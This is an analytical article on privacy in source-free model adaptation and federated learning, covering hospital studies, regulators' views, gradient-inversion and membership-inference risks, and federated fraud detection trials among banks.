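Liang and colleagues described transferring a model instead of data as a way to protect privacy, and gave hospital records as an example. Medical researchers often repeat the argument. *VP-SFDA* describes adapting a CT model to another hospital's MRI scans as "safeguarding patient confidentiality", and Shi, Li and Qi (2025), in *HEAL*, cite growing demands for clinical data privacy. Outside medicine, Zhong, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-DMoE*, say that their method can use private data because it needs only the trained models.

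When the original hospital shares its model without the patient records, nobody can steal the records in transit and the new hospital cannot misuse them. But the new hospital receives the entire model, which it can query without limit and inspect down to every parameter. It can therefore attempt membership inference and other attacks more easily than an outsider who sees only a few predictions. Whether the model counts as personal data depends on how well such attacks work.

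Kim and colleagues' position is hard to defend. They avoid sending even summary statistics about the original scans because they say these could expose something about the data. Yet the network they send has about 11 million parameters fitted to those scans, and networks of this type normally store averages of their internal features from training. They call the method privacy-preserving, but they tested only how well it detects tuberculosis.

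Wu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation without Model Transferring*, warned that a transferred model is open to membership inference, and used such an attack to compare their method with ordinary source-free ones. In their method, the original model stays with its owner, who uses it to label a public collection of images and returns only the label for each image, without a probability. The new site trains its own model on those labels, then adapts it to local data.

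This approach reduces what the new site learns about the original model, but it is less accurate than SHOT. On pictures of household and office objects, the unadapted model scored 59.8%, SHOT 71.2%, and the method without model transfer 66.3%. Training on labelled local pictures gave 83.7%. A hospital would also need a suitable public collection of medical images.

### Making an adapted model forget a disease

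Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether a model adapted to a new site could still recognise categories that were in its original data but missing from the new site's training data. On office objects, it identified 90.1% of images from the missing categories.

The leak was smaller in the medical test, which adapted a model from Stanford's CheXpert X-rays to a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. A recent source-free method still recognised the missing conditions in 16.0% of cases, though this figure varied widely between runs. SHOT recognised them in 20.2%.

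Their remedy trains the model to stop predicting these categories. The developer starts with an artificial image and alters it until the model assigns a high probability to a forbidden condition. The developer then sets that probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion. For example, if the model gives 80% to the forbidden condition and 15% and 5% to two others, the new targets are 0%, 75% and 25%. The model trains towards these targets while adapting to the real scans, and the developer keeps updating the artificial image as the model changes.

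| Test | Missing categories, before → after | Other categories, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 16.0% → 0% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Office objects | 90.1% → 0% | 76.8% → 76.6% |
| Household and office objects | 58.1% → 0% | 75.8% → 75.1% |
| Mixed pictures and drawings | 38.7% → 0% | 67.7% → 65.6% |

Forgetting therefore reduced accuracy on the remaining categories by at most about 2 points. The X-ray model improved slightly, though within the variation between runs, and remained 1.5 points below a model trained from the start without the forbidden conditions. The timing of forgetting also mattered. On the household and office objects, forgetting before adaptation left 52.0% accuracy on the missing categories, while forgetting afterwards reduced accuracy on the others to 58.2%.

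Devalapally and colleagues say that removing such traces is essential for complying with the GDPR and HIPAA, but their main measurement has little to do with either law, because a model that recognises pneumonia has learned a general pattern rather than information about any one patient.

They also ran a form of membership inference on the mixed pictures and drawings, to test whether an attacker could tell if a whole category had been in the training data. The attack's success rate fell from 64.5% to 42.2% with the remedy. This test does not measure whether someone could detect an individual patient's scan, which a patient would want to know.

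The remedy also can't protect the original hospital's patients from the new hospital, because the new hospital must already have the original model to carry out the forgetting. It can only limit what later users of the adapted model find out. To guard against the new hospital, the original hospital would have to act before sending the model, for instance by training it with differential privacy and testing it with attacks that use those patients' scans. The new hospital would then start with a less accurate model, and source-free adaptation depends heavily on how accurate the model's first predictions are.

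## Medical models trained across many hospitals

Source-free adaptation passes a finished model from one hospital to another, while in federated learning several hospitals train a model together. Federated learning helps most with diseases that no single hospital sees often enough to train a model alone. Glioblastoma, for example, is the most common malignant brain tumour, but its incidence is only about 3 in 100,000 people. Even common cancers are becoming collections of rare ones as doctors divide them by genetic profile, according to *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a study of anal cancer. More hospitals will therefore have too few cases of each type to train a model on their own.

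### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, in which a central server (the coordinator) runs the training in rounds:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records, often for a single pass.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters, or the changes in them.
4. The coordinator averages what it receives, weighting each hospital by its number of patients.
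5. The coordinator sends out the average and starts the next round, until the model stops improving.

In symbols, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is hospital $k$'s version after local training, $n_k$ is its number of patients, and $n$ is the total across all $K$ hospitals.

Suppose three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients jointly train a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. One parameter, the weight the model gives to age, starts the round at 0.5. Local training moves it to 0.7 at the largest hospital, 0.4 at the middle one and 1.2 at the smallest. The new shared value is the average weighted by number of patients, 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.66. If each hospital counted equally, it would be 0.77. A much higher value seems to suit the smallest hospital's patients, but that hospital's result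 counts for only a tenth of the average.

### Why differing patients cause trouble

If every hospital took one plain training step per round, using all its records, the weighted average of their parameters would match the result of the same step on the pooled records. But sending parameters back and forth is slow, so hospitals usually take many steps before they report. During those steps, each hospital's copy of the model moves towards parameters that fit its own patients, which researchers call client drift.

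Drift can bias the result. For example, two hospitals of equal size might be fitting one parameter $w$, with an error of $w^2$ at the first and $9(w-1)^2$ at the second. The error on their pooled records is lowest at $w = 0.9$, which is closer to the second hospital's best value because its error rises faster as $w$ moves away from that value. If each hospital minimises its own error in every round, they report 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5 however many rounds they run.

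Taking fewer local steps reduces the drift but requires more rounds. A variant called FedProx penalises each copy for moving far from the shared model. Hospitals can also fine-tune the finished model on their own patients' data, which gives each hospital a slightly different model.

### What secure aggregation hides

The coordinator needs only the total of the hospitals' contributions, and secure aggregation lets it calculate that total without seeing any single contribution. In the pneumonia example, each hospital multiplies its parameter by its number of patients. Each pair of hospitals then agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its result and the other subtracts from its result.

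| Hospital | True contribution | Secret numbers | Sent to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 4,200 | +5,000 and +2,000 | 11,200 |
| Middle | 1,200 | −5,000 and +7,000 | 3,200 |
| Smallest | 1,200 | −2,000 and −7,000 | −7,800 |
| Total | 6,600 | 0 | 6,600 |

The coordinator divides 6,600 by 10,000 patients and gets 0.66, as before. Real systems choose the secret numbers so that each message looks completely random, and they must be able to recover the total if a hospital drops out during a round.

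Secure aggregation does not hide the total or the shared model. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own contribution from the total to get the other's. Secure aggregation also makes mistakes harder to trace, because the coordinator cannot inspect individual updates to find which hospital sent an unusual one.

### Two large federations

In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a network to outline glioblastomas on MRI scans. Their dataset covered 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Sixteen sites had supplied the 231 public cases used to train the starting model. Another 49 joined the federated training, each holding back a fifth of its cases for validation, and the remaining six supplied 590 cases for testing only.

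The starting model's outlines of the tumour core, the part relevant to surgery, overlapped with the experts' by 62% on average. Federated training improved this overlap by 33%, to about 82%. At the six sites that took no part in training, it improved by 27%.

The starting model was a weak baseline because it had been trained on only 185 cases. For a harder test, the researchers had the four largest sites each train their own model from the same starting point, then combined the four models' predictions. On 154 outside cases, the federated model was not significantly better than this combination. It was also not significantly better than an earlier federated model trained on fewer than half as many patients from 35 sites. The researchers think there was little room for improvement, because the earlier model already differed from the experts no more than experts differ from one another.

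*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes a model built with 16,148 cases from 20 institutions. The model predicts how much oxygen a patient will need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at an emergency department. It combines a chest X-ray with age, vital signs and blood tests, and gives a score from 0 (no extra oxygen) through 0.75 (a ventilator) to 1 (death). The institutions trained it for 200 rounds, each making one pass through its own records per round. According to the study's supplement, the institutions had between 24 and 2,994 cases each, and the share of patients who tested positive ranged from 4.9% to 100%.

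For the 24-hour prediction, models trained at a single site averaged an AUROC of 79.5% on that site's own patients and 66.7% across all the sites. The shared model averaged 92.0% on both. At the largest of three hospitals outside the federation, it correctly flagged 95.0% of the patients who needed a ventilator or died within 24 hours, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the others.

Part of this gain arises because some of the local models must have been poor. A site with 24 cases that uses 70% of them for training has about 17 patients to learn from. It would make more sense for such a hospital to borrow a model from a larger one. Dayan and colleagues tested that option too, and at the small sites the shared model clearly beat models trained on larger datasets at five Boston-area sites. NVIDIA organised the study, and the researchers used its software for the training.

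### Comparisons with pooled records

If a shared model is more accurate than a single hospital's model, that shows more data helps. To find out whether federation itself reduces accuracy, researchers have to train another model on the same records, pooled in one place. Neither of these projects did so, because they were designed to avoid pooling records. Pati and colleagues do cite their own earlier simulations, in which federated and pooled training gave almost identical results.

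Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*. They used records from 22,234 people with HIV at six clinics in Latin America and the Caribbean, and simulated a federation by splitting the dataset by clinic. The table gives the AUROC of the best method of each kind.

| Prediction | Own clinic only | Federated | Pooled |
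|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 1 year | 74.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Death within 3 years | 73.6% | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| Tuberculosis | 83.1% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| AIDS-related cancer | 76.5% | 78.4% | 77.9% |

The federated models came within half a point of the pooled ones on every task. They beat the clinics' own models by only 0.8 to 1.9 points, far less than in the COVID-19 study. The clinic in Haiti, with 13,456 patients, gained almost nothing, while the smaller clinics in Mexico and Honduras gained much more.

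Differences between clinics mattered as well as size. Jackson and colleagues also divided the Brazilian patients into artificial clinics and made the clinics progressively less alike. Federated models got worse as the differences grew. For cancer, a clinic with very unusual patients got better results by training a model on its own data alone.

Pooled results from earlier mortality studies also show little loss. *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, a meta-analysis, found an average AUROC of 81% for federated models and 82% for centralised ones, with wide margins of error. None of the studies it covered reported calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual death rates. This is a serious omission for federated models because death rates can differ a lot between hospitals, so a shared model may overstate the risk at some and understate it at others.

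Federated training can also make predictions worse at some hospitals even when it improves them on average. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared local and federated models at 21 Brazilian hospitals with 17,022 patients. Federation raised the AUROC of a small neural network by 6.0 points on average but lowered it by 8.8 at one hospital. The clearest gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest, with 86, gained 36.8 points with a method based on decision trees, but its test set had only about 17 patients, and the plausible range for the gain was 9 to 63 points. Logistic regression gained just 0.2 points on average, probably because local records were enough to fit its few parameters.

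These comparisons all leave out the difficulties of a hospital network. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) set out to tackle them in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*. They installed their software at university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, with a coordinator in Darmstadt, and trained a model to outline colorectal cancer on tissue slides. The federated model scored an average overlap of 75.4%, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on the pooled slides. With only 12 training cases, this is weak evidence that federation improves accuracy. The score was lowest in Leipzig, at 69.1%. The researchers suspect client drift, because Leipzig's slides came from Munich while the other two hospitals' slides came from Cologne.

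The project used public slides, so it tested the network and software without putting the hospitals' own patients at risk. Training on those patients' records would require local approval and much more preparation.

### What an update can reveal

Hospitals calculate their updates from patients' records, and in the simplest case anyone who sees an update can recover those records. Suppose a hospital trains a logistic regression on one patient, aged 70 with a temperature of 39°C. The model's predicted risk of death was 40%, and the patient died, so the error is −0.6. The update contains a gradient for each parameter, which is the error multiplied by that parameter's input. The gradients are −42 for age, −23.4 for temperature and −0.6 for the constant term, whose input is always 1. Dividing the age and temperature gradients by −0.6 gives 70 and 39, the patient's exact record.

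When a hospital trains on thousands of patients before reporting, it mixes their contributions, so this shortcut no longer works. With neural networks, attackers use gradient inversion. They start with a made-up image, calculate the gradient it would produce, and keep changing the image until its gradient matches the one the hospital sent. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have extended such attacks to large batches, information gathered over several rounds, and text.

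*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) is more reassuring, concluding that rebuilding images this way appears improbable with modern image models, even when an update comes from a single image. This conclusion applies to a coordinator that may try to learn from the updates but follows the rules. Ziller and colleagues recovered nearly every scan in their test because their simulated coordinator secretly redesigned the model. The conclusion is also about images, so it is less reassuring for a hospital that trains on tables of blood tests, and it does not rule out membership inference.

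Hospitals can limit leaks by adding noise with DP-SGD, but this lowers accuracy, as already seen with chest X-rays. Dayan and colleagues tried sending only the largest 25% of the changes in each update, and the model performed about as well. This exposes less information to an eavesdropper, but without added noise there is no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Pati and colleagues relied on encrypted connections and trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that shield data during processing. They considered this sufficient because the sites knew and trusted each other.

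### How regulators judge federated learning

The European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD, addressed these leaks in a joint paper (European Union, 2025). They warn developers not to assume that updates or the finished model are anonymous. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, has to check in each case whether someone could extract information about a person from what the hospitals exchange, and should do so when designing the system. The regulators accept that rebuilding training records is difficult and in most cases may be impossible. They list secure aggregation, trusted execution environments and differential privacy as possible safeguards, along with ordinary security for each hospital's computers. The paper describes the technology and does not commit the European supervisor to a policy.

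The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2023), takes much the same view but is firmer that organisations should combine federated learning with other protections, such as secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption or differential privacy. In a guest post for the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the ICO also recommends a "motivated intruder" test at each stage to check whether a determined person could identify anyone. It adds that differential privacy can make a model's output anonymous only with enough noise.

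Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, assessed a plan by Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In its March 2023 summary, IMY found that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training a model on its own patients' data. But it also found that combining the two models would disclose personal data, because either provider could attack the shared model to learn about the other's patients, even if this would be "cumbersome". Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret, and IMY did not settle whether an exception applied.

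IMY limited this conclusion to the project it reviewed. A federation of 50 hospitals might get a different answer, and so might the same two providers today. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymity, the test is what means people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone, so two public hospitals could argue that neither would attack the other's patients. They would still need evidence for that claim. Secure aggregation would not provide it, because with only two participants, each can work out the other's contribution from the total.

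Kollnig and Inverarity, writing for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, are more sceptical about the legal benefits. They argue that hospitals that plan a federation together may all be controllers, depending on how involved each one is. Under European case law, an organisation can be a controller without seeing any personal data, so a coordinator that helps decide the purpose of the training could be one too. In their view, federated learning gives little relief from the GDPR and may make some duties harder to meet. Nobody can inspect all the records for bias. If a patient asks for their data to be erased, developers usually cannot reverse the training, and retraining from scratch would involve every hospital.

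They are right about the duties but give too little weight to what happens to the records. In a pooled project, each hospital hands over a copy of its records and has to trust someone else to protect it, use it only as agreed and delete it on time. In a federation, each hospital keeps control of access and can stop taking part at any time. The joint European and Spanish paper notes that a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone's records, and that local processing can help a hospital show in its impact assessment that the project is proportionate. Federated learning does not, however, reduce the amount of data that each hospital uses itself.

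Federation also seems to make agreements easier to reach, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Dayan and colleagues recruited their institutions between March and May 2020 and published the model by the end of October. The pandemic surely helped, and each institution still needed ethics approval or an exemption. France's regulator, CNIL, has given legal and technical support to a federated project that Lille University Hospital and the research institute Inria run between health data warehouses, according to its *Digital health and EdTech*.

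### The cost of preparation, computing and repairs

Much of the work happens before training starts. In the brain tumour project, security officers at the sites interviewed the researchers and reviewed their software. Each site then had to find a technical lead and suitable hardware, usually a dedicated workstation, and test the connection. Sites also had to align every scan to a standard brain, remove the skull and face, and have experts correct the tumour outlines following a shared protocol. Pati and colleagues describe many emails and calls, and warn that this effort will remain "a huge roadblock" without better tools.

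Poorly prepared data is hard to detect from outside the site that holds it. One site in the project had 46 cases with faulty outlines, and the researchers discovered the problem only after training had finished. If the records had been pooled, someone could have compared the files with those from other sites. Similarly, Dayan and colleagues could not study their model's failures at most sites because they had no access to the patients' records.

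Hospital firewalls are another obstacle, because they normally block connections from outside. Babendererde and colleagues used a relay server to pass messages between the hospitals and the coordinator, so no hospital had to open its firewall. Their larger training run, on breast cancer slides, took almost 14 hours. Overlap was above 75% after three hours and had risen only to 76.4% by the end.

One hospital's connection sometimes slowed to 30 megabits per second, which delayed everyone. At that speed, a model with 49.5 million parameters, the size of the chest X-ray network described earlier, would take about 53 seconds to send. Sending it both ways for 200 rounds would take nearly six hours, not counting training time. Encrypting the updates homomorphically would make the messages larger.

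The effect on energy use is less clear, because the German project measured time, not electricity. A pass through the 12 colorectal cases took 69.6 seconds in the federation and 90.4 seconds on pooled data. The federation was faster because three hospitals' computers worked at once, but their combined running time was up to 209 seconds, so it may well have used more energy.

Clinics with few resources may struggle most with these costs, even though small clinics often gain the most accuracy. Jackson and colleagues suggest methods that need only one or a few rounds, which a statistician at each clinic might be able to run without special infrastructure, but they expect these methods to be less accurate.

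## Fraud detection across banks

When a customer sends money to someone at another bank, each bank holds only part of the payment's history, which gives banks a reason to train models together. The sender's bank may know that the customer has never sent money abroad before, while the recipient's bank knows that the recipient opened the account last week, but either fact alone means little. Hospitals mostly lack this reason to train together because a hospital usually holds the whole of a patient's scan.

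Criminals can exploit the fact that each bank sees only its own transactions. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, 2026) describes a launderer who splits one large transfer into hundreds of small payments across a dozen banks. The payments at each bank look unremarkable, so none of the banks raises an alarm.

### Detecting crime and protecting customers' data

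Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to monitor their customers' payments and report suspicious ones. A bank can do this with its own records, because the GDPR lets organisations process personal data to meet a legal obligation. That obligation does not obviously cover giving every customer's payment records to a competitor. Banks must also keep their suspicions confidential and generally may not tell customers about the reports, so they are reluctant to share lists of suspected accounts.

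Panth and Nigam go further and overstate the law by claiming that the GDPR prohibits banks from sharing identifiable data without explicit, ongoing consent. Consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and the GDPR's recitals name fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Consent would also be useless here, since launderers would refuse it. Proportionality is the harder problem, because banks would have to pool the payment records of millions of innocent customers to find a few launderers.

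Dutch banks tried this with real payments through a joint venture called Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). According to AML Intelligence (2021), the banks pseudonymised their customers' data and regularly sent it to TMNL, which linked it across banks, looked for unusual patterns and sent alerts back. Despite the pseudonymisation, the Dutch privacy regulator and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, raised serious privacy concerns. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*, a hostile legal commentary, reports that opponents called the system a "dragnet" and that the banks kept sharing data for three and a half years regardless.

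In July 2024 the banks decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, as O'Donoghue reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024). The regulation applies from July 2027. Banks will still be able to form partnerships to exchange information about clients and transactions if they first notify their supervisor and carry out a data protection impact assessment, according to the consultancy Projective Group (2025). Federated learning could help with that assessment, but the banks would still need a legal basis for the training.

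### Five simulated banks

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether banks could learn about fraud from each other without sharing payment records. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and DeepTempo, simulated five banks and did not use any real bank's records. Each simulated bank had 200,000 artificial payments, of which 0.5–0.6% were fraudulent.

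The frauds came in four types: payments handled by a phone mast far from the customer's usual location, unusual amounts from accounts opened hours earlier, payments from accounts dormant for months, and bursts of activity too large for the type of account. No bank had examples of all four types in its training data.

The banks trained a small neural network with federated averaging, in which a coordinator averages their models after each round. After 20 rounds, the shared model had an average F1 of 90.3%. Models that the banks trained alone averaged 64.3%, and a model trained on the pooled payments scored 92.5%. The shared model converged in three to five rounds. FedProx, the variant designed to limit drift between participants, did not change the final score.

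The improvement over local models partly reflects the experiment's design. Each F1 score is an average over fraud types, including types missing from a bank's own training data. A bank that scored 95% on two familiar types and 34% on two unfamiliar ones would average about 64%. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to unfamiliar types, and some banks scored above 94% on these after federated training. Real banks encounter overlapping types of fraud, so they would probably gain less from federated training. The 2.2-point gap between the shared and pooled models is better evidence about federation, because both models were trained on the same frauds.

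The experiment also does not solve the problem of detecting a transfer that a launderer has split into small payments across banks. The model classifies each payment separately. A bank can learn from the others what a suspicious payment looks like, but it still cannot see that the few small payments it handles are connected to hundreds at other banks.

### The cost of noise in missed frauds

In a separate experiment, the banks trained for 100 rounds with DP-SGD, which limits each payment's influence on the model and adds noise. The table converts the F1 scores into missed frauds by assuming that precision equals recall, since Roth and colleagues do not report either figure for these models.

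| Epsilon | Average F1 | Frauds missed per 1,000, if precision equals recall |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 92.0% | 80 |
| 50 | 88.9% | 111 |
| 10 | 87.9% | 121 |
| 1 | 79.1% | 209 |

If precision equals recall, F1 equals both, so for every 1,000 frauds, a model with an F1 of 79.1% catches 791, misses 209 and raises 209 false alarms. At an epsilon of 1, the banks would miss 129 more frauds per 1,000 than without noise, and raise 129 more false alarms. They could catch some of those frauds by lowering the alarm threshold, but they would also question more innocent customers.

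F1 falls by about 3 points at an epsilon of 50, which provides almost no formal privacy guarantee. Tightening epsilon to 10 lowers F1 by only 1 more point, but going from 10 to 1 lowers it by almost 9. Even the model with an epsilon of 1 scores higher than the local models' 64.3%, although those had trained for only 20 rounds.

An epsilon of 10 guarantees little privacy, although Roth and colleagues call the guarantee strong. The guarantee also covers single payments rather than a customer's full history, which may include hundreds of payments a year. The paper's code sets delta, the small chance that the guarantee fails, at 1 in 100,000. That is about one divided by the number of payments each bank trained on, and it should be far smaller.

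### The US-UK prize challenge

The American and British governments had already set researchers a problem closer to the split transfer, in which the useful facts about a single payment are held in different places. Their challenge ran from July 2022 to March 2023 and offered $1.6 million in prizes across financial crime and pandemic forecasting. For the financial part, Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, created artificial data for an imaginary payment network and its banks.

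The network held the payments, with their amounts, currencies and stated account details. The banks held the correct account details and a flag marking each account as normal, under monitoring, suspended and so on. The network had to learn to spot anomalous payments with the banks' help, but without obtaining their customer data. Federated averaging does not fit this arrangement because it assumes every participant holds the same kind of record about different people.

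In the British contest, judges awarded up to 35 points out of 100 for privacy and 20 for accuracy, according to DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, the competition platform's guide for entrants. Efficiency was worth up to 20 points, and usability, innovation and adaptability made up the rest. An entry had to meet a minimum standard of both privacy and accuracy before it could score on anything else. Teams also had to report their accuracy under strong, moderate and weak privacy. The guide suggested an epsilon of about 5 for "weak" privacy, half the figure that Roth and colleagues call strong.

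Independent attackers, called red teams, then tried to break the best entries. In the American contest, seven teams submitted complete systems for detecting financial crime and four advanced to this stage, as Qi recounts in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*. The red teams had full access to the code for two and a half weeks. Because federated learning alone can leak data, all the top teams had added differential privacy, and most had also added encryption or other cryptographic protection.

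### How the Rutgers design kept its accuracy

*U.S.-U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, by Asif, Min and colleagues, describes the method used by the American winner, a team from Rutgers University. The method uses Bloom filters, which are strings of bits that record whether an item belongs to a list without storing the item. Suppose a filter has ten bits, all set to 0. Adding one account sets bits 2, 5 and 9 to 1, and adding another sets bits 1, 5 and 7. To check whether an account is on the list, a computer looks up that account's bits. If any of them is 0, the account is definitely not listed. If all are 1, it probably is, although an account with bits 1, 2 and 9 would pass even though it was never added. A longer filter makes such false matches rarer.

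In the contest, the system worked like this:

1. The banks jointly create a secret key, which they do not give to the payment network.
2. Each bank uses the key to scramble the details of its valid, unflagged accounts, and adds the results to a filter.
3. The network collects the filters and combines them by setting a bit to 1 if any bank has set it.
4. For each payment, the network sends a coded version of the sender's and recipient's details to the sending bank, which returns them scrambled with the secret key.
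5. The network looks up both accounts in the combined filter. If one is missing, either its details are wrong or its bank has flagged it.
6. The network adds the answers to its payment records, adds noise to sensitive features such as how often someone sends money, and trains a classifier on the result.

In this design, the network trains a single classifier instead of averaging several models. The training table is almost the same as it would have been if the banks had handed over their account records. Apart from the added noise, which the pooled version also had, accuracy can suffer only when an account passes the filter by accident.

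The contest measured average precision. A model ranks all payments from most to least suspicious, and the score averages the precision as an investigator works down the list and finds more anomalies. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random one would score about 1% because 1% of the roughly three million payments were anomalous. The Rutgers model scored about 91% with only the network's data and 97% with the banks' data added. The table compares the American finalists when all the data was in one place and when the organisers split it in three different ways.

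| Team | Pooled data | Federated, three ways of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers | 97.4% | 97.5%, 97.5%, 89.4% |
| PPMLHuskies | 98.0% | 94.9%, 96.1%, 94.8% |
| Visa Research | 79.5% | 52.2%, 51.2%, 45.8% |
| ILLIDAN Lab | 44.6% | 67.8%, 64.7%, 64.7% |

Asif and colleagues attribute the 89.4% to a fault in the competition platform. If they are right, federation did not measurably lower their system's score. It lowered the score of Visa's system by at least 27 points on the same task, so a large loss in one design is poor evidence that the task makes such a loss unavoidable. The Rutgers system also ran quickly, needing 17 minutes for the network and less than one for each bank in a test with four banks, although a single computer simulated all of them.

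The noise in this system protects less than DP-SGD does because it covers only selected sensitive features and the step that derives rules from the flags. Its epsilon of 1 is therefore not comparable with an epsilon of 1 for a whole model.

### What the network can still learn

The extra column in the network's table reveals information about customers. If a payment to an account went through last month and the same details now fail the check, the network can infer that the bank has flagged the account. Asif and colleagues accept that some leakage of this kind is inevitable. Anyone who has the classifier can compare its alarms with those of a model trained without the banks' data, and the additional alarms point to flagged accounts.

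Most of what an attacker learned from the warfarin models came from a general link between genes and doses. A flag, by contrast, is a fact about one customer, whose name the network has. A participating bank would therefore be disclosing personal data and would need a legal basis for doing so, however well the system scrambled the account details in transit.

Asif and colleagues also assume that participants follow the procedure and do not collude. Every bank holds the secret key, so one dishonest employee could pass it to the network, which could then test any account. A malicious bank could also submit a filter full of false entries and make the classifier worse.

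The flags were the weak point of other entries too. In NIST's *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge*, the winning red team on the US side, from ETH Zurich, reports attacks that revealed with near-perfect accuracy whether an account was flagged. Two of its members, Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023), write in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that they significantly compromised every system they evaluated, across both parts of the contest. They were surprised by how many entries were flawed because the designers had misunderstood the requirements or how the parties interact.

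A confidentiality agreement prevents the attackers from saying which systems they broke and how. Rutgers kept first place after the attacks, so the judges presumably thought its system's weaknesses were tolerable. The organisers have not released the test details, so a bank considering the design can read its privacy proof and code but not the attackers' findings.

### Swift's trial with 13 institutions

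Swift later ran its own trial. Before it began, FStech's *Swift and Google to use advanced AI and federated learning* reported a plan to combine federated learning with trusted execution environments, the protected chip areas also used in the brain tumour project. In September 2025, Swift (2025) announced results from experiments with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. A model trained across the participants on ten million artificial transactions was "twice as effective" at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

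The announcement gives no detection rates. If "twice as effective" means twice as many frauds caught, the rate could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, and the single-institution model cannot have caught more than half. Swift also gives no figure for false alarms, and a model can catch more fraud by flagging more payments. Swift does not report results for a model trained on the pooled transactions, so the trial does not show whether federation reduced accuracy.

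In a second experiment, the institutions checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. This is closer to what a bank would need to catch a split transfer, but Swift published no measurements for it.

### Artificial fraud and real fraud

All three projects used artificial payments, and artificial fraud can be much easier to detect than real fraud. In the data that Roth and colleagues generated, normal accounts were at least 12 weeks old, while the accounts in the new-account frauds were less than six hours old. Normal accounts had been active within the past week, while dormant ones had been idle for at least 90 days. A one-line rule could therefore separate either the new or the dormant accounts from the normal ones. A real fraudster who noticed the account-age rule could evade it by opening an account at least 12 weeks before using it.

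The prize challenge had a similar problem. Some of its anomalies were payments with incorrect account details, which a receiving bank could often catch by checking its own records. Asif and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits a task where the flag contains much of the useful information, and that good rules would be harder to extract from other kinds of bank data.

Labels in real bank data are also less reliable. The creator of an artificial dataset knows which payments are fraudulent, whereas a bank knows only about the frauds that someone has discovered. If nobody noticed a laundering scheme, its payments are labeled normal in the training data, and a model that correctly flags similar ones appears to be raising false alarms.

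A model's F1 also depends on how common fraud is. The five simulated banks had a million payments in total, 5,490 of them fraudulent. If the shared model's precision and recall were both 90.3%, it would miss about 533 frauds and raise about 533 false alarms. If fraud were ten times rarer, and the model still missed the same share of frauds and wrongly flagged the same share of legitimate payments, it would catch about 496 of 549 frauds but raise about 535 false alarms. More than half of its alarms would then be wrong, and its F1 would fall from 90.3% to about 63%.

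Researchers use artificial data largely because banks cannot release real payment data, so the rules that make these techniques attractive also make them hard to test. Work on linked payments has the same limitation. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (October 2026) treats payments as a network of accounts and measures what banks gain from sharing transaction counts and account states, but it relies on a synthetic benchmark, AMLworld.

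Results on real transactions are scarce. *DPxFin*, a March 2026 paper on federated laundering detection, mentions an earlier federated model that researchers tested on six months of real data "with high accuracy", but gives no figures. Accuracy is also a poor measure when so few payments are criminal. TMNL processed real payments for years, but there seem to be no public figures on how much laundering it found that the banks would have missed. Swift said it would use real transactions in a second phase, after recruiting more participants, but does not appear to have published any results from that phase.

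Financial authorities have reported encouraging but inconclusive results. The most specific come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Its Project Aurora simulated 29 institutions in six countries, and *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that the first phase detected three times as much laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80%. BIS concluded that collaborative analysis finds laundering networks more effectively than institutions working alone. However, this data was also artificial, and BIS said that "more work is needed". A second phase is meant to explore real-world use, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

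Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and America's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network were available to advise entrants in the prize challenge. Neither appears to have published a view on whether a bank could rely on the kind of system entrants built to meet its monitoring duties. The question matters because a privacy technique that reduces detection could help a bank comply with privacy law but put it in breach of those duties.

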